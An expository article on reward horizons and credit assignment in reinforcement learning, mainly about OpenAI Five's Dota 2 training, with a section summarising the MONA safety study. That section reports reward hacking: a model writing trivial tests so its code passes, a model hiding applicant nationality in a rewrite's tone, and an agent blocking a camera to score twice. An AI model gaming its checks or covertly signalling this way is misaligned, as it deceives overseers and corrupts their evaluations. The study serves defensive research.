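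One response is to learn with several discounts at once. *Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026) presents an agent that keeps a separate set of value estimates for each discount and mixes them according to how confident it is in each state. Its gains over the best single discount were largest on two simple control tasks with delayed rewards, swinging a pendulum and driving a car up a hill, and small on a pole-balancing task.

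### How hard a distant reward is to find

An agent can fully value a distant win and still never discover how to get it. If a game has A possible actions at each of T steps and only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the agent might have to try nearly all Aᵀ sequences. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) asked why real algorithms often need far less experience than this.

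They call their measure the effective horizon. Despite the name, it describes how hard a task is to learn and is different from the horizon that γ sets. Its definition rests on a simple procedure. At each step, the procedure tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence it plays on at random to the end of the game, repeats this m times and averages the total rewards. It then takes the first action of the best sequence. This requires T²Aᴴ steps of experience, where

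H = k + log_A m

with k and m chosen to make H as small as possible while giving at least an even chance of finding the best policy. H is roughly the number of moves that an agent must search exhaustively if it judges everything after them by random play.

H is about as long as the game if only one complete sequence of actions earns a reward. If every correct action earns a point, H is close to 1 and hardly depends on the game's length, even when all the points arrive together at the end. A good first move still raises the average final score when the rest of the play is random, so the procedure can identify it.

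A reward is hard to find when a good early move makes no visible difference unless many later moves are also right. Delay alone does not make it hard to find. In Dota 2, a gold lead may help even a clumsy team, while an elaborate trap may pay off only if all five heroes carry it out.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 tasks from Atari games and other common benchmarks, shortened where necessary so that a computer could list every state. In 104 of them, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would lead to the best results if all later actions were random. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, solved 80 of these 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon H was at most 10.2. PPO learned to solve this task in fewer than 1.5 million training steps, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case.

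Across the tasks that PPO solved, the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience needed. Another measure, which ignores rewards beyond a fixed window, had a correlation of 0.69. The effective horizon predicted less consistently how much shaped rewards would speed up learning. Its correlation with the speedup was higher than the other measure's for PPO (0.48 against 0.20) but lower for DQN (0.35 against 0.70).

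The original theory covered only games without chance. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends it to games with random events, using a new algorithm that explores at random. The algorithm's results resembled those of PPO and DQN about as closely as those two resembled each other, although it failed on some tasks they solved. Nobody can list every state of Dota 2, so its effective horizon remains unknown. The original measure also leaves out generalisation, the ability to apply what works in one situation to similar ones, which players constantly need in such a large game.

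### Blocking credit between steps

If long strategies depend on credit flowing from late rewards to early actions, blocking that flow should prevent an agent from learning them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind as a safety measure against multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want. The multi-step kind requires at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

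MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA trains it only on

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. This is equivalent to setting γ to 0 and letting the overseer supply the foresight. The overseer must judge whether the action looks like a good idea, without seeing how it turns out. An agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

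The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first two, both methods used the same rewards, so they differed only in whether the first step could get credit for rewards earned at the second.

A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and earned reward if they were correct. It then wrote code and earned reward if the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. A model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

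In one experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer in the data. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances more critically for some applicants than for others. Its decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality. The model trained with MONA made the same decisions regardless of nationality and scored about as well as possible without that information.

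An agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in both and score twice. When trained with MONA, it pushed in only one box, as intended.

In the third setting, the team also lengthened the horizon gradually. The agent at first failed the task, then did it properly, and then cheated. When they made the overseer's judgements less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed. In a later experiment, they started with an agent that already blocked the camera, and MONA training stopped it from doing so.

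These are the most direct tests of the mechanism, because the researchers changed how credit flowed and saw a particular strategy appear or disappear. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, and the team designed all three settings to encourage cheating. In the coding task, they told the model it was a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

The protection also fails if the overseer's judgement depends on results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model completed the second step, and the quality of its decision determined the overseer's approval of the first step. The first step was therefore still rewarded for its consequences, and the trained model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal.

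Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved of it. Because of the lower reward, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably check.

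MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step or guarantee that an agent will be short-sighted. The team points out that language models trained only to predict the next word still write coherent paragraphs. Blocking credit removes one source of long-range strategy, but an agent may already have learned it in earlier training.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, shows how much the outcome depends on the overseer. Heath re-examined the published data from a version of the box task trained with PPO. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA with a perfect overseer led to no cheating and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases.

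Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat, so the result does not show that a learned overseer would stop a capable agent from cheating.

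## OpenAI Five: how long its horizon was and what lengthening it did

OpenAI Five's reward horizon grew during training from about one minute to 14 minutes, almost a third of a match. Comparing the one-minute figure with the agent's mature play therefore makes its long-range strategy seem more puzzling than it is. But OpenAI later trained a second agent with a horizon of only six minutes, and it beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games.

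### Learning from two seconds at a time

The agent that beat the world champions came from a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. It played its current self in 80% of its games and earlier versions in the rest, so that it could still beat strategies its latest opponents no longer used. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes on a team, and each made about 20,000 decisions per match.

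The machines running these games sent their data to the learner in 34-second segments. The learner computed its updates from random batches of 16-step (2.1-second) samples from those segments. Berner and colleagues found that a delay of a few extra minutes between playing and learning slowed training significantly.

PPO limited how far each update could change the policy. Once an action had become about 20% more likely than when the agent chose it, PPO stopped raising its probability for that batch.

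The learner scored each action by adding up the gaps between successive value estimates after it. Each gap counted 5% less than the one before, on top of the discount γ. At that rate, a gap's weight halves in under two seconds and falls to about 2% after ten seconds.

Winning a fight therefore had almost no direct effect on what the agent learned from an action it took five minutes earlier. Whatever OpenAI Five learned about events minutes away came almost entirely from bootstrapping on its own value estimates.

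### From one minute to fourteen

In the earlier run OpenAI described in June 2018, the half-life rose from 46 seconds to five minutes, so H reached about seven and a half minutes. In the run that produced the agent that beat the world champions, H rose from 60 to 840 seconds. The table shows how much weight a reward keeps at the horizons OpenAI used in this run and in its later experiments.

| Reward horizon (H) | Half-life | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away | Weight of a win 45 minutes away | Where OpenAI used it |
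|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 42 seconds | 0.00005 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | Start of the final run |
| 180 seconds | 2.1 minutes | 0.04 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Start of the second agent, Rerun |
| 360 seconds | 4.2 minutes | 0.19 | 0.0006 | End of Rerun |
| 840 seconds | 9.7 minutes | 0.49 | 0.04 | End of the final run |
| 1 hour | 42 minutes | 0.85 | 0.47 | Experiment with reward only for winning |

A win gains weight as it gets closer. At H = 840 seconds, a win in a 45-minute match has 4% of its full weight at the start and 49% with ten minutes to go. In a shorter match, the win has more weight at the start. The agent's second game against the world champions lasted 21 minutes, so the win began with about 22% of its full weight.

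News coverage has confused these figures. techyes' *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence*, a repost of a Verge article about the August 2018 defeats, gives a "reward half-life" of 14 minutes. Fourteen minutes is the final value of H, and the corresponding half-life is just under ten minutes. If the reported figure was H, the agent already had its longest horizon when it lost in August, so its later improvement probably did not come from lengthening the horizon further.

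The main run does not isolate the effect of the longer horizon. OpenAI adjusted settings when progress levelled off, tried many changes in the same run and reversed some of them, while the agent kept training and the game changed.

### What the agent earned along the way

OpenAI's staff wrote the reward function at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of Dota 2, and made only minor changes later. These are its main weights:

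| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, a building inside the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on its position | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
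| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

The agent received two-thirds of the reward for destroying a building gradually, as the building lost health, and the rest when it fell, so attacking a tower brought reward from the first hit.

Heroes grow much stronger during a match, so they kill more and earn more near the end. To keep the late game from dominating what the agent learned, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

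0.6^(t/10)

where t is the number of minutes since the match began. A barracks is worth 6 points at the start but only about 1.3 after 30 minutes, while a win is still worth 5. As a match went on, the rewards therefore shifted towards winning, whatever the discount.

OpenAI also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own, so a gain for one team was a loss for the other. A setting called team spirit determined how much heroes shared, from 0, where each hero kept its own reward, to 1, where all five received the team's average. OpenAI raised it from 0.3 to 1 during the run. With full sharing, a hero loses nothing by leaving gold for a teammate who earns as much reward from it, so some behaviour that looks like patience may be cooperation.

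Even at its longest horizon, the agent's opening play depended mostly on intermediate rewards, because discounting left the final result with so little weight. Suppose an opening move raises a team's chance of winning a 45-minute match by ten percentage points. A win gives each of the five heroes 5 points and a loss takes 5 from each, so the move is worth 5 points to the team before discounting. At H = 840 seconds, it is worth only 0.2 points, while landing the killing blow on a single enemy soldier early in the match earns about 0.4.

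Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but the theorem that keeps the best policy unchanged does not apply to them. The team found by accident that an agent could win more often without earning more shaped reward. While investigating a fault, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. The altered agent won about 55% of games against the original, but its shaped reward was about the same. The team believes training had missed this improvement because it barely changed the shaped reward.

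The final agent still relied on hand-written rules for items, abilities and the courier. These rules also kept heroes supplied with healing items and chose which items each hero kept ready to use. In training, OpenAI randomized item purchases, partly by drawing on what people usually buy for each hero, which was the system's only use of data from human games.

OpenAI Five therefore had to learn how to earn gold, but not which expensive item to save for. The team believed the agent could have played better without the rules, but left them in place because the agent had already reached a superhuman level.

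### Giving a skilled agent a longer horizon

In the most direct test of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with H = 180 seconds and continued training copies of it with different horizons, keeping one copy at 180 seconds for comparison. They then measured how often each copy beat the original agent. They chose a skilled agent because they did not expect long-range planning from beginners.

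Copies of OpenAI Five with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest tested, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. The team concluded that its method could assign credit accurately over long periods and learn actions that maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead.

The three-minute horizon had limited the agent's performance, and more training at that horizon did not make up the difference. This is good evidence for part of the view that the horizon is a limit. PPO also benefited from the longer horizon without any hierarchy, which is evidence against the idea that long horizons need new methods. The shrinking gains are harder to interpret. Perhaps few decisions in Dota 2 depend on what happens more than ten minutes later, or perhaps the value function predicts such distant events too poorly to help.

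The win rate also doesn't show which decisions changed. A longer horizon lets an agent prepare earlier, but it also gives winning more weight relative to gold and kills. Ten minutes before the end, a win has 4% of its full weight at H = 180 seconds and 43% at H = 720. An agent might win more often just because it stops collecting gold sooner and finishes the match. Separating these effects would require comparing what the copies did in the same situations.

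### Rerun won with six minutes

After the championship match, OpenAI trained a new agent called Rerun from scratch, mainly to test "surgery", the method it had used more than twenty times to change OpenAI Five's network or game without restarting training. Rerun had the final network, rules and code from the start, and used about a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI Five.

The team trained Rerun with a horizon H of 180 seconds for the first 20 days, then gradually raised H to 360 seconds. They rated it with TrueSkill, a system in which an agent that acts at random scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning roughly 80% of games. Rerun had reached 232 when the team began raising H, compared with 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions.

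After two months of training, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had trained with horizons of up to 840 seconds. Rerun used a shorter horizon, so at the start of a 45-minute match its objective gave a win less than a thousandth of its full weight. Berner and colleagues therefore list the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that turned out not to matter.

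Rerun's result shows that, with these shaped rewards, an agent can reach a very high level with a horizon less than a seventh as long as a typical match. It does not show that a six-minute horizon is better than a fourteen-minute one, because OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill after its many operations, while Rerun was trained from scratch. The team had also planned to raise Rerun's horizon to fourteen minutes and expected it to keep improving, but stopped training once it had overtaken OpenAI Five.

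Rerun's skill fell when it began to use an item called Divine Rapier. A hero who dies drops the rapier, and an enemy can pick it up, so one death can transfer a great deal of power. OpenAI's team hypothesized that rewards then varied so much that the agent could not learn a reliable value function. When the team repeated the training without the rapier, skill kept rising. If this explanation is right, the difficulty came from how much the rewards varied rather than how far in the future they were.

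OpenAI Five avoided this problem, possibly because it encountered the rapier only after team spirit reached 1, when all five heroes shared their rewards. The order in which an agent encounters parts of a game can therefore affect what it learns, even if the final rules are the same.

### Rewarding only the win

OpenAI also ran a small-scale experiment in which the agent received reward only for the result of the match, with H set to one hour. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. A hand-written bot that could beat beginners, but not amateurs, scored about 100.

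The agent learned much more slowly than one with shaped rewards, and its rating stayed far below the 254 of the version that beat the champions. In the games the team watched, it seemed to play less effectively at the beginning but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. Bootstrapping would produce this pattern, because information about the result spreads backwards from the end of a match and reaches the opening last. But early moves also tend to affect the result less, which makes good ones harder to recognise with any method.

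The one-against-one agent that OpenAI rewarded only for winning reached a semi-professional level. It scored 70 on a different scale, on which the best agent with shaped rewards scored 90. The agent rewarded only for winning also stopped improving for a while midway through training, whereas OpenAI's agents usually improved smoothly.

Both experiments are evidence against the strongest version of the view that designers supplied the strategy. Agents can learn to play competently, and even to coordinate five heroes, without being rewarded for gold or towers. But the five-a-side agent was weak in the opening, where preparation for later events matters most. Its result does not show that an agent with far more training could discover professional strategy without intermediate rewards.

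The five-a-side experiment also changed two things at once by combining the new reward with a much longer horizon. OpenAI had little choice, because with H = 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away has less than a millionth of its full weight and would have given almost no training signal for the opening. None of these experiments combined a short horizon with reward for winning alone, which would have been the hardest test of whether agents can learn strategies that extend beyond the horizon.

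### Patience and haste in its play

At one stage, OpenAI Five's heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight anyone who approached. Berner and colleagues describe this as a trap that gave more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the gold available in the other lanes. They introduced the random lane assignments for this reason, with a penalty of 0.15 points for each second in the wrong lane.

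The team later compared training with and without these random lane assignments and found that they helped little. This makes it less likely that the assignments explain why the agent gave up its own safe lane, where its heroes could most easily collect gold, to control the enemy's safe lane. But the comparison covered only early training, so the assignments may have mattered later.

Giving up the safe lane meant sacrificing gold, but the move may have made up for that within a few minutes. OpenAI explained that the exchange moved the fighting to the side of the map that was harder for the enemy to defend. Heroes who win there can then attack a tower.

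The agent's approach to gold changed more gradually. Early in training, it sought large group fights instead of building up resources. It could win in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but if it fell behind, it had no way to recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later it began to concentrate gold on its strongest heroes, press hard with group attacks when well ahead, and avoid fights and gather resources when behind.

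The agent gathered gold when it was behind, which is better evidence of strategy than a fixed preference for gold would be, because its reward function was the same whether it was winning or losing. It had learned to take a fight in some positions and avoid the same fight in others. But gold earns reward immediately, so gathering it does not show how far ahead the agent planned. The horizon also grew during the training run, so it is hard to tell whether the change in play came from a longer horizon or from more practice.

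Even at the end, OpenAI Five concentrated its gold less than human teams do. Professional teams usually play around two heroes who become strong fairly early. According to Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019), OpenAI Five kept all five heroes ready for battle for at least the first 15 to 20 minutes. Some heroes pulled ahead later, but the gap remained smaller than in human teams. OpenAI had noticed the same tendency in 2018 and said it made the team's damage peak sooner and helped it win quickly.

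We would expect an agent that preferred early payoffs to play this way, but it may also be a good way to play Dota 2, because a team that is strong at minute 15 may never need a single powerful hero at minute 40.

OpenAI Five also used up items, and used abilities that take a long time to recharge, more readily than human players, who tend to save both in case a better opportunity comes. The discount alone explains this poorly. At H = 840 seconds, waiting two minutes reduces a reward's weight by only 13%, so an ability that would be clearly more useful in two minutes was still worth saving. Another possible explanation is that human players are too cautious.

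The agent was similarly quick to buy back heroes, which means paying gold to revive them immediately after they die. It did so early in the first game against the world champions. According to Player.One's *AI sweeps TI8 champion OG*, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, explained that the AI generally favoured tactics with short-term gains. Brockman also wrote during the match that humans in test games had laughed at the bots' buybacks and then lost.

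The reward function may also explain this habit. It rewarded heroes for gaining gold but did not penalize them for spending it, so a buyback did not directly reduce the agent's reward. The agent could learn about the indirect drawbacks, such as having to wait longer for the next item, only through the value function. An agent with the same horizon but a penalty for spending gold might have bought heroes back less often.

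### Long games against professionals

Berner and colleagues' paper lists the major matches and how long each game lasted. Every game that OpenAI Five won in August 2018 was short.

| Period | Wins | Length of wins | Losses | Length of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 3 | 17 to 25 minutes | 5 | 36 to 52 minutes |
| October 2018 | 3 | 32 to 49 minutes | 0 | |
| January to April 2019 | 9 | 17 to 38 minutes | 0 | |

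Judging by the August results, OpenAI Five appears able to win only before long-term strategy becomes important. After its first defeat at The International, The Register (2018) suggested that it had lost because it lacked the long-term strategy that human players had honed. OpenAI described the agent as giving way to "various high-level strategic pushes" in the first game there.

In OpenAI Five's second defeat, according to techyes, one human player gathered resources to build up a powerful hero while four teammates kept the bots busy. The bots did not seem to respond, and the hero later helped destroy them. Mike Cook, an AI games researcher at the University of Falmouth, said this style was natural for people but "extreme long-term planning" for bots.

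Losses may also be long for other reasons. A team with an early lead can win quickly, and a strong defence can prolong a losing game. In one of the five losses, the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for the agent. OpenAI (2018) reported that the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before that game began.

OpenAI was also still changing the agent shortly before The International. It had switched the agent to a single, vulnerable courier six days before announcing the results. The agent had previously relied on several couriers that enemies could not kill, which constantly brought healing items so that its heroes could keep attacking. OpenAI did not think the courier change caused the defeats. Its staff had also been adjusting the learning rate in the last few days, hoping for a surprise improvement, and later listed this among the project's bloopers.

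By October, OpenAI Five had beaten the professional team Lithium three times, twice in games of more than 48 minutes with the preset hero line-ups from The International. Lithium may have been weaker than the teams in August, but these games show that the agent no longer depended on a quick victory. If the agent's horizon had already reached 14 minutes in August, further training is a likelier reason for this change than a longer horizon.

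In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. About five minutes into the first game, OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in quick succession. At about 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes, gathered its team in the middle lane and advanced. It won after 38 minutes. *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, a report by WIN.gg, noted that OpenAI Five's heroes often survived fights with very little health. In the second game, OpenAI Five was taking barracks by minute 17 and won just before minute 21.

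The pseudonymous writer gwern was impressed but had doubts about the agent's long-term strategy. In gwern's view, OG never put OpenAI Five far enough behind to test whether it could recover, and never forced the kind of long game that the agent had lost in August. The agent might have fixed its weakness, or it might have become so strong early in the match that OG could not expose it. The victory shows that the agent could beat the best human team at this restricted form of Dota 2, but it is weaker evidence of how well the agent played late in a match.

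### How the public won 42 games

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online. It played 3,193 teams in 7,257 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Its 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some right after choosing heroes. Excluding these, its win rate was still about 99%.

The first human victory came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes. Altogether, 29 teams won at least once, and one team won ten games.

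ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how that team did it. Its players avoided group fights, where OpenAI Five was strongest, and split-pushed, which means attacking buildings in separate lanes. They also killed the bots' soldiers before they reached the humans' base. Buildings in Dota 2 have extra protection when heroes attack without soldiers nearby, so the bots' attacks became much less effective.

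The players used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and get away. They bought items that did extra damage to buildings. Once the bots' ancient was exposed, the players destroyed it quickly, and OpenAI Five reacted too slowly to defend it.

We would expect an agent with a short horizon to be weak against split-pushing, which exploits an opponent that chases nearby fights while it loses ground elsewhere. But even an agent with a horizon of a few seconds should have avoided the final mistake of leaving its ancient undefended, because an attack on the ancient threatens defeat within moments and the agent lost reward as its ancient lost health.

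Unfamiliarity better explains that mistake. OpenAI Five had learned by playing itself, and because it preferred group fights, it may rarely have faced this kind of attack. It had also not learned to deal with invisible heroes, although Brockman thought it could with more training. He considered the scripted parts a clear weakness that training would not fix.

The rules may have hidden the weakness from other teams. Both sides had to choose from 17 of the full game's 117 heroes, and a participant in the discussion that gwern started pointed out that this pool left out the mobile heroes who are best at split-pushing. But WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning, so every team faced the same version. People could therefore repeat whatever worked against it.

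## Whether OpenAI Five planned ahead or only reacted well

Two explanations fit the strategy that OpenAI Five showed over whole matches. The agent may have represented future steps, such as an attack on a particular tower, and chosen its actions to bring them about. Or it may have learned many good habits, each suited to the current situation, which added up to a strategy because one good position tends to lead to another. Berner and colleagues asked whether the agent planned to attack a given tower or only dealt as much damage as it could in the next few seconds.

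An agent could follow a long-range strategy either by planning ahead or by acting on habit. The two kinds of agent would differ in unfamiliar situations, where a planner can work out a new strategy but an agent with only habits has to use the closest one it knows.

An agent that plans should also differ internally from one that only reacts. A planner's network should contain information about coming steps, and changing that information should change what the agent does. Extra time to compute before acting should also help a planner. If the agent only reacts, an observer might still be able to forecast its next attack, since similar positions usually lead to similar events. But the agent would not use the forecast information to choose its actions, so editing that information would not change what it does.

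### Reading the agent's memory

OpenAI Five's network carried a memory of 4,096 units for each hero from one decision to the next. Raiman and colleagues reasoned that little else could keep a hero on a consistent course over a long stretch of play. If the agent had plans, the contents of this memory, called the hidden state, should reveal them.

Researchers trained small neural networks, called decoders, to predict events from the agent's hidden state alone, such as destroying an enemy building, losing one of the team's own, reaching a region of the map, killing or dying. Training the building decoders did not alter the agent, so any information they found in the hidden state came from the agent's ordinary training.

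Each decoder for a milestone, such as the fall of a tower, learned to match a label that shrinks as the event gets further away:

yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before a tower falls and is multiplied by γ for each step further back. Because the formula takes the maximum, only the next event affects the label. For predictions of rewards, such as gold, the team used a discounted sum instead.

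The decoders were trained on 34-second segments of play, and most segments ended before the event the decoder was predicting. In those cases, the team replaced the missing label with the decoder's own prediction at the end of the segment, a method called bootstrapping.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, after using another 4,000 to choose the threshold for counting a prediction as a yes. The decoders made better and earlier predictions from hidden states taken later in training. Predictions of the team's own attacks on buildings peaked by version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's attacks improved until the last version, 56,000. The researchers concluded that the agent planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

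These versions probably belong to Rerun, OpenAI's second agent, since Berner and colleagues use the same numbering for it. If so, predictions of the team's own attacks stopped improving while the reward horizon was still three minutes. They may have improved before that because the agent learned to plan, or because its play became more regular, which would make its next attack easier to forecast from the current position.

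### Two attacks against OG

In the first of the two games against OG, the decoders predicted that OpenAI Five would attack the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later it was about to do so. By then the decoders also predicted attacks on towers inside the enemy base, and it attacked those 29 seconds later.

In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. The team had reached that tower 27 seconds later, and the predictions now included an attack on a tower on the left side of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero came to defend the second tower, and the decoders stopped predicting an attack there.

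Berner and colleagues describe two similar changes in the first game. Two of OpenAI Five's heroes attacked a tower, and their predictions of destroying it rose, then fell to zero when OG's heroes chased them away. Later, all five heroes attacked another tower. Just before it fell, a few defenders arrived, and most of the five chased them far away.

The dropped predictions show that the agent was not following a fixed script. It may have abandoned a plan, but a good forecast of a purely reactive agent would also change when a defender appeared. Leaving a nearly destroyed tower to chase enemies looks like opportunism, although driving off the defenders may have been the sensible next step.

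The predictions distinguished between heroes. The decoders sometimes predicted that one or two heroes would take no part in an attack, and the replay showed those heroes busy elsewhere. This is more informative than predicting only that a tower was about to fall, but the heroes' positions on the map may have been enough to show who would stay out of the attack.

### How far ahead the decoders could see

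Raiman and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent planned for subgoals "minutes before they are executed", but in the body of the paper they give 30 to 90 seconds. OpenAI Five finished training with a reward horizon of 840 seconds, and 90 seconds is about a ninth of that. The result therefore shows information reaching far beyond the two-second update window, but not beyond the reward horizon.

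The decoders could hardly have found longer plans, however. Their own discount factor was 1 − 1/900, which corresponds to a horizon of two minutes. It was separate from the discount on the agent's rewards, and it made distant events almost invisible:

| Time until the event | Label the decoder had to match |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.78 |
| 55 seconds | 0.63 |
| 90 seconds | 0.47 |
| 5 minutes | 0.08 |
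| 10 minutes | 0.007 |

An attack ten minutes away gets nearly the same label as one that never happens. The display for the games against OG covered an even shorter period, marking only the buildings that heroes would attack within 60 seconds. The study therefore gives no reason to think that the agent's plans, if it had any, stopped at 90 seconds.

### Forecasting the winner

One decoder predicted without a discount whether the team would win, so its forecast extended to the end of the match. In the first game against OG, the predicted chance of winning fell after OpenAI Five lost three heroes early on, then reached 95% after it made three kills at about 18 minutes.

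Versions of Rerun that replayed the same game eventually gave nearly the same forecasts as the original agent, although OpenAI had trained the two separately. At version 5,000, Rerun still played badly but could already predict to some extent which positions led to a win.

A forecast of the winner is weak evidence of planning. Berner and colleagues point out that spectators who have hardly played Dota 2 can estimate which team is ahead. Someone can know that the team with more gold usually wins without knowing how the match will end. This decoder was also the only one whose training affected the agent, although with a very small weight, so the information it read may not have come only from learning to play.

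Two forecasts of the end of the match influenced OpenAI Five's play, but through hand-written code, so the network did not have to plan for them to have an effect. The drafting program used the win forecast to choose heroes before the match. Another decoder predicted each hero's final wealth rank within its team, and the item-buying script used this to decide which heroes should buy items for the whole team.

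### Why readable information may go unused

Decoders can predict an event from the agent's hidden state even when the agent is not planning that event, such as a hero's death. In one scene, the predicted chance that a hero would die rose sharply as enemies chased it, and the hero then narrowly escaped.

An attack on a tower is different because the agent benefits from it, but the decoder's success still doesn't show that the agent used the information. The hidden state also encodes the present, including where the heroes are and how much health the tower has left, and a decoder can learn what usually follows. Raiman and colleagues did not train a comparison decoder on the game observations alone, which would have shown how much of the future is predictable from the present.

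*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a network that plays chess by drawing its next move on a picture of the board. The network's internal activity predicted the opponent's reply and the network's own follow-up better than a description of the board that included the true first move. The activity therefore contained information about later moves beyond what that description provided, but the network might not use it.

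To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the network's behavior changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody showed it a board or told it the rules. Yet probes, which are simple models that read information from a network's activity, could recover the whole position. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

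*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) treats probing followed by intervention as an established method and applies it to networks that choose routes. Intervention can also provide evidence against planning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that language models wrote out what looked like a search through future moves, but a short-sighted process drove their decisions.

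Raiman and colleagues read OpenAI Five's hidden state but did not edit it. The best evidence that game-playing networks can plan comes from smaller games.

### Editing the plans of a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by ordinary reinforcement learning. Like OpenAI Five, it had a recurrent memory but no built-in search or model of the game.

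The researchers counted the Sokoban agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. To test whether it formed plans, they trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes predicted this far more accurately from the agent's internal activity than from the visible board. Together, their predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

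The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples. In one, its internal plan first followed an obvious but blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it acted. An agent that acted only on habit should gain little from seeing the same board for five more steps.

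For the third condition, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then edited the agent's internal activity, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route.

When the researchers edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% when they added random patterns of similar size. When they edited the route for a box, the agent pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1%. OpenAI Five never had this kind of test. However, the researchers ran these tests on simple levels they had made by hand.

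In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on difficult standard levels, using an agent they had trained themselves. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

The result is especially relevant to short horizons because this agent was trained with a discount factor of 0.97, which gives a reward horizon of about 33 steps and a half-life of about 23. Each update used stretches of only 20 steps. The agent's internal activity therefore held information about its own moves beyond both the update window and the reward horizon.

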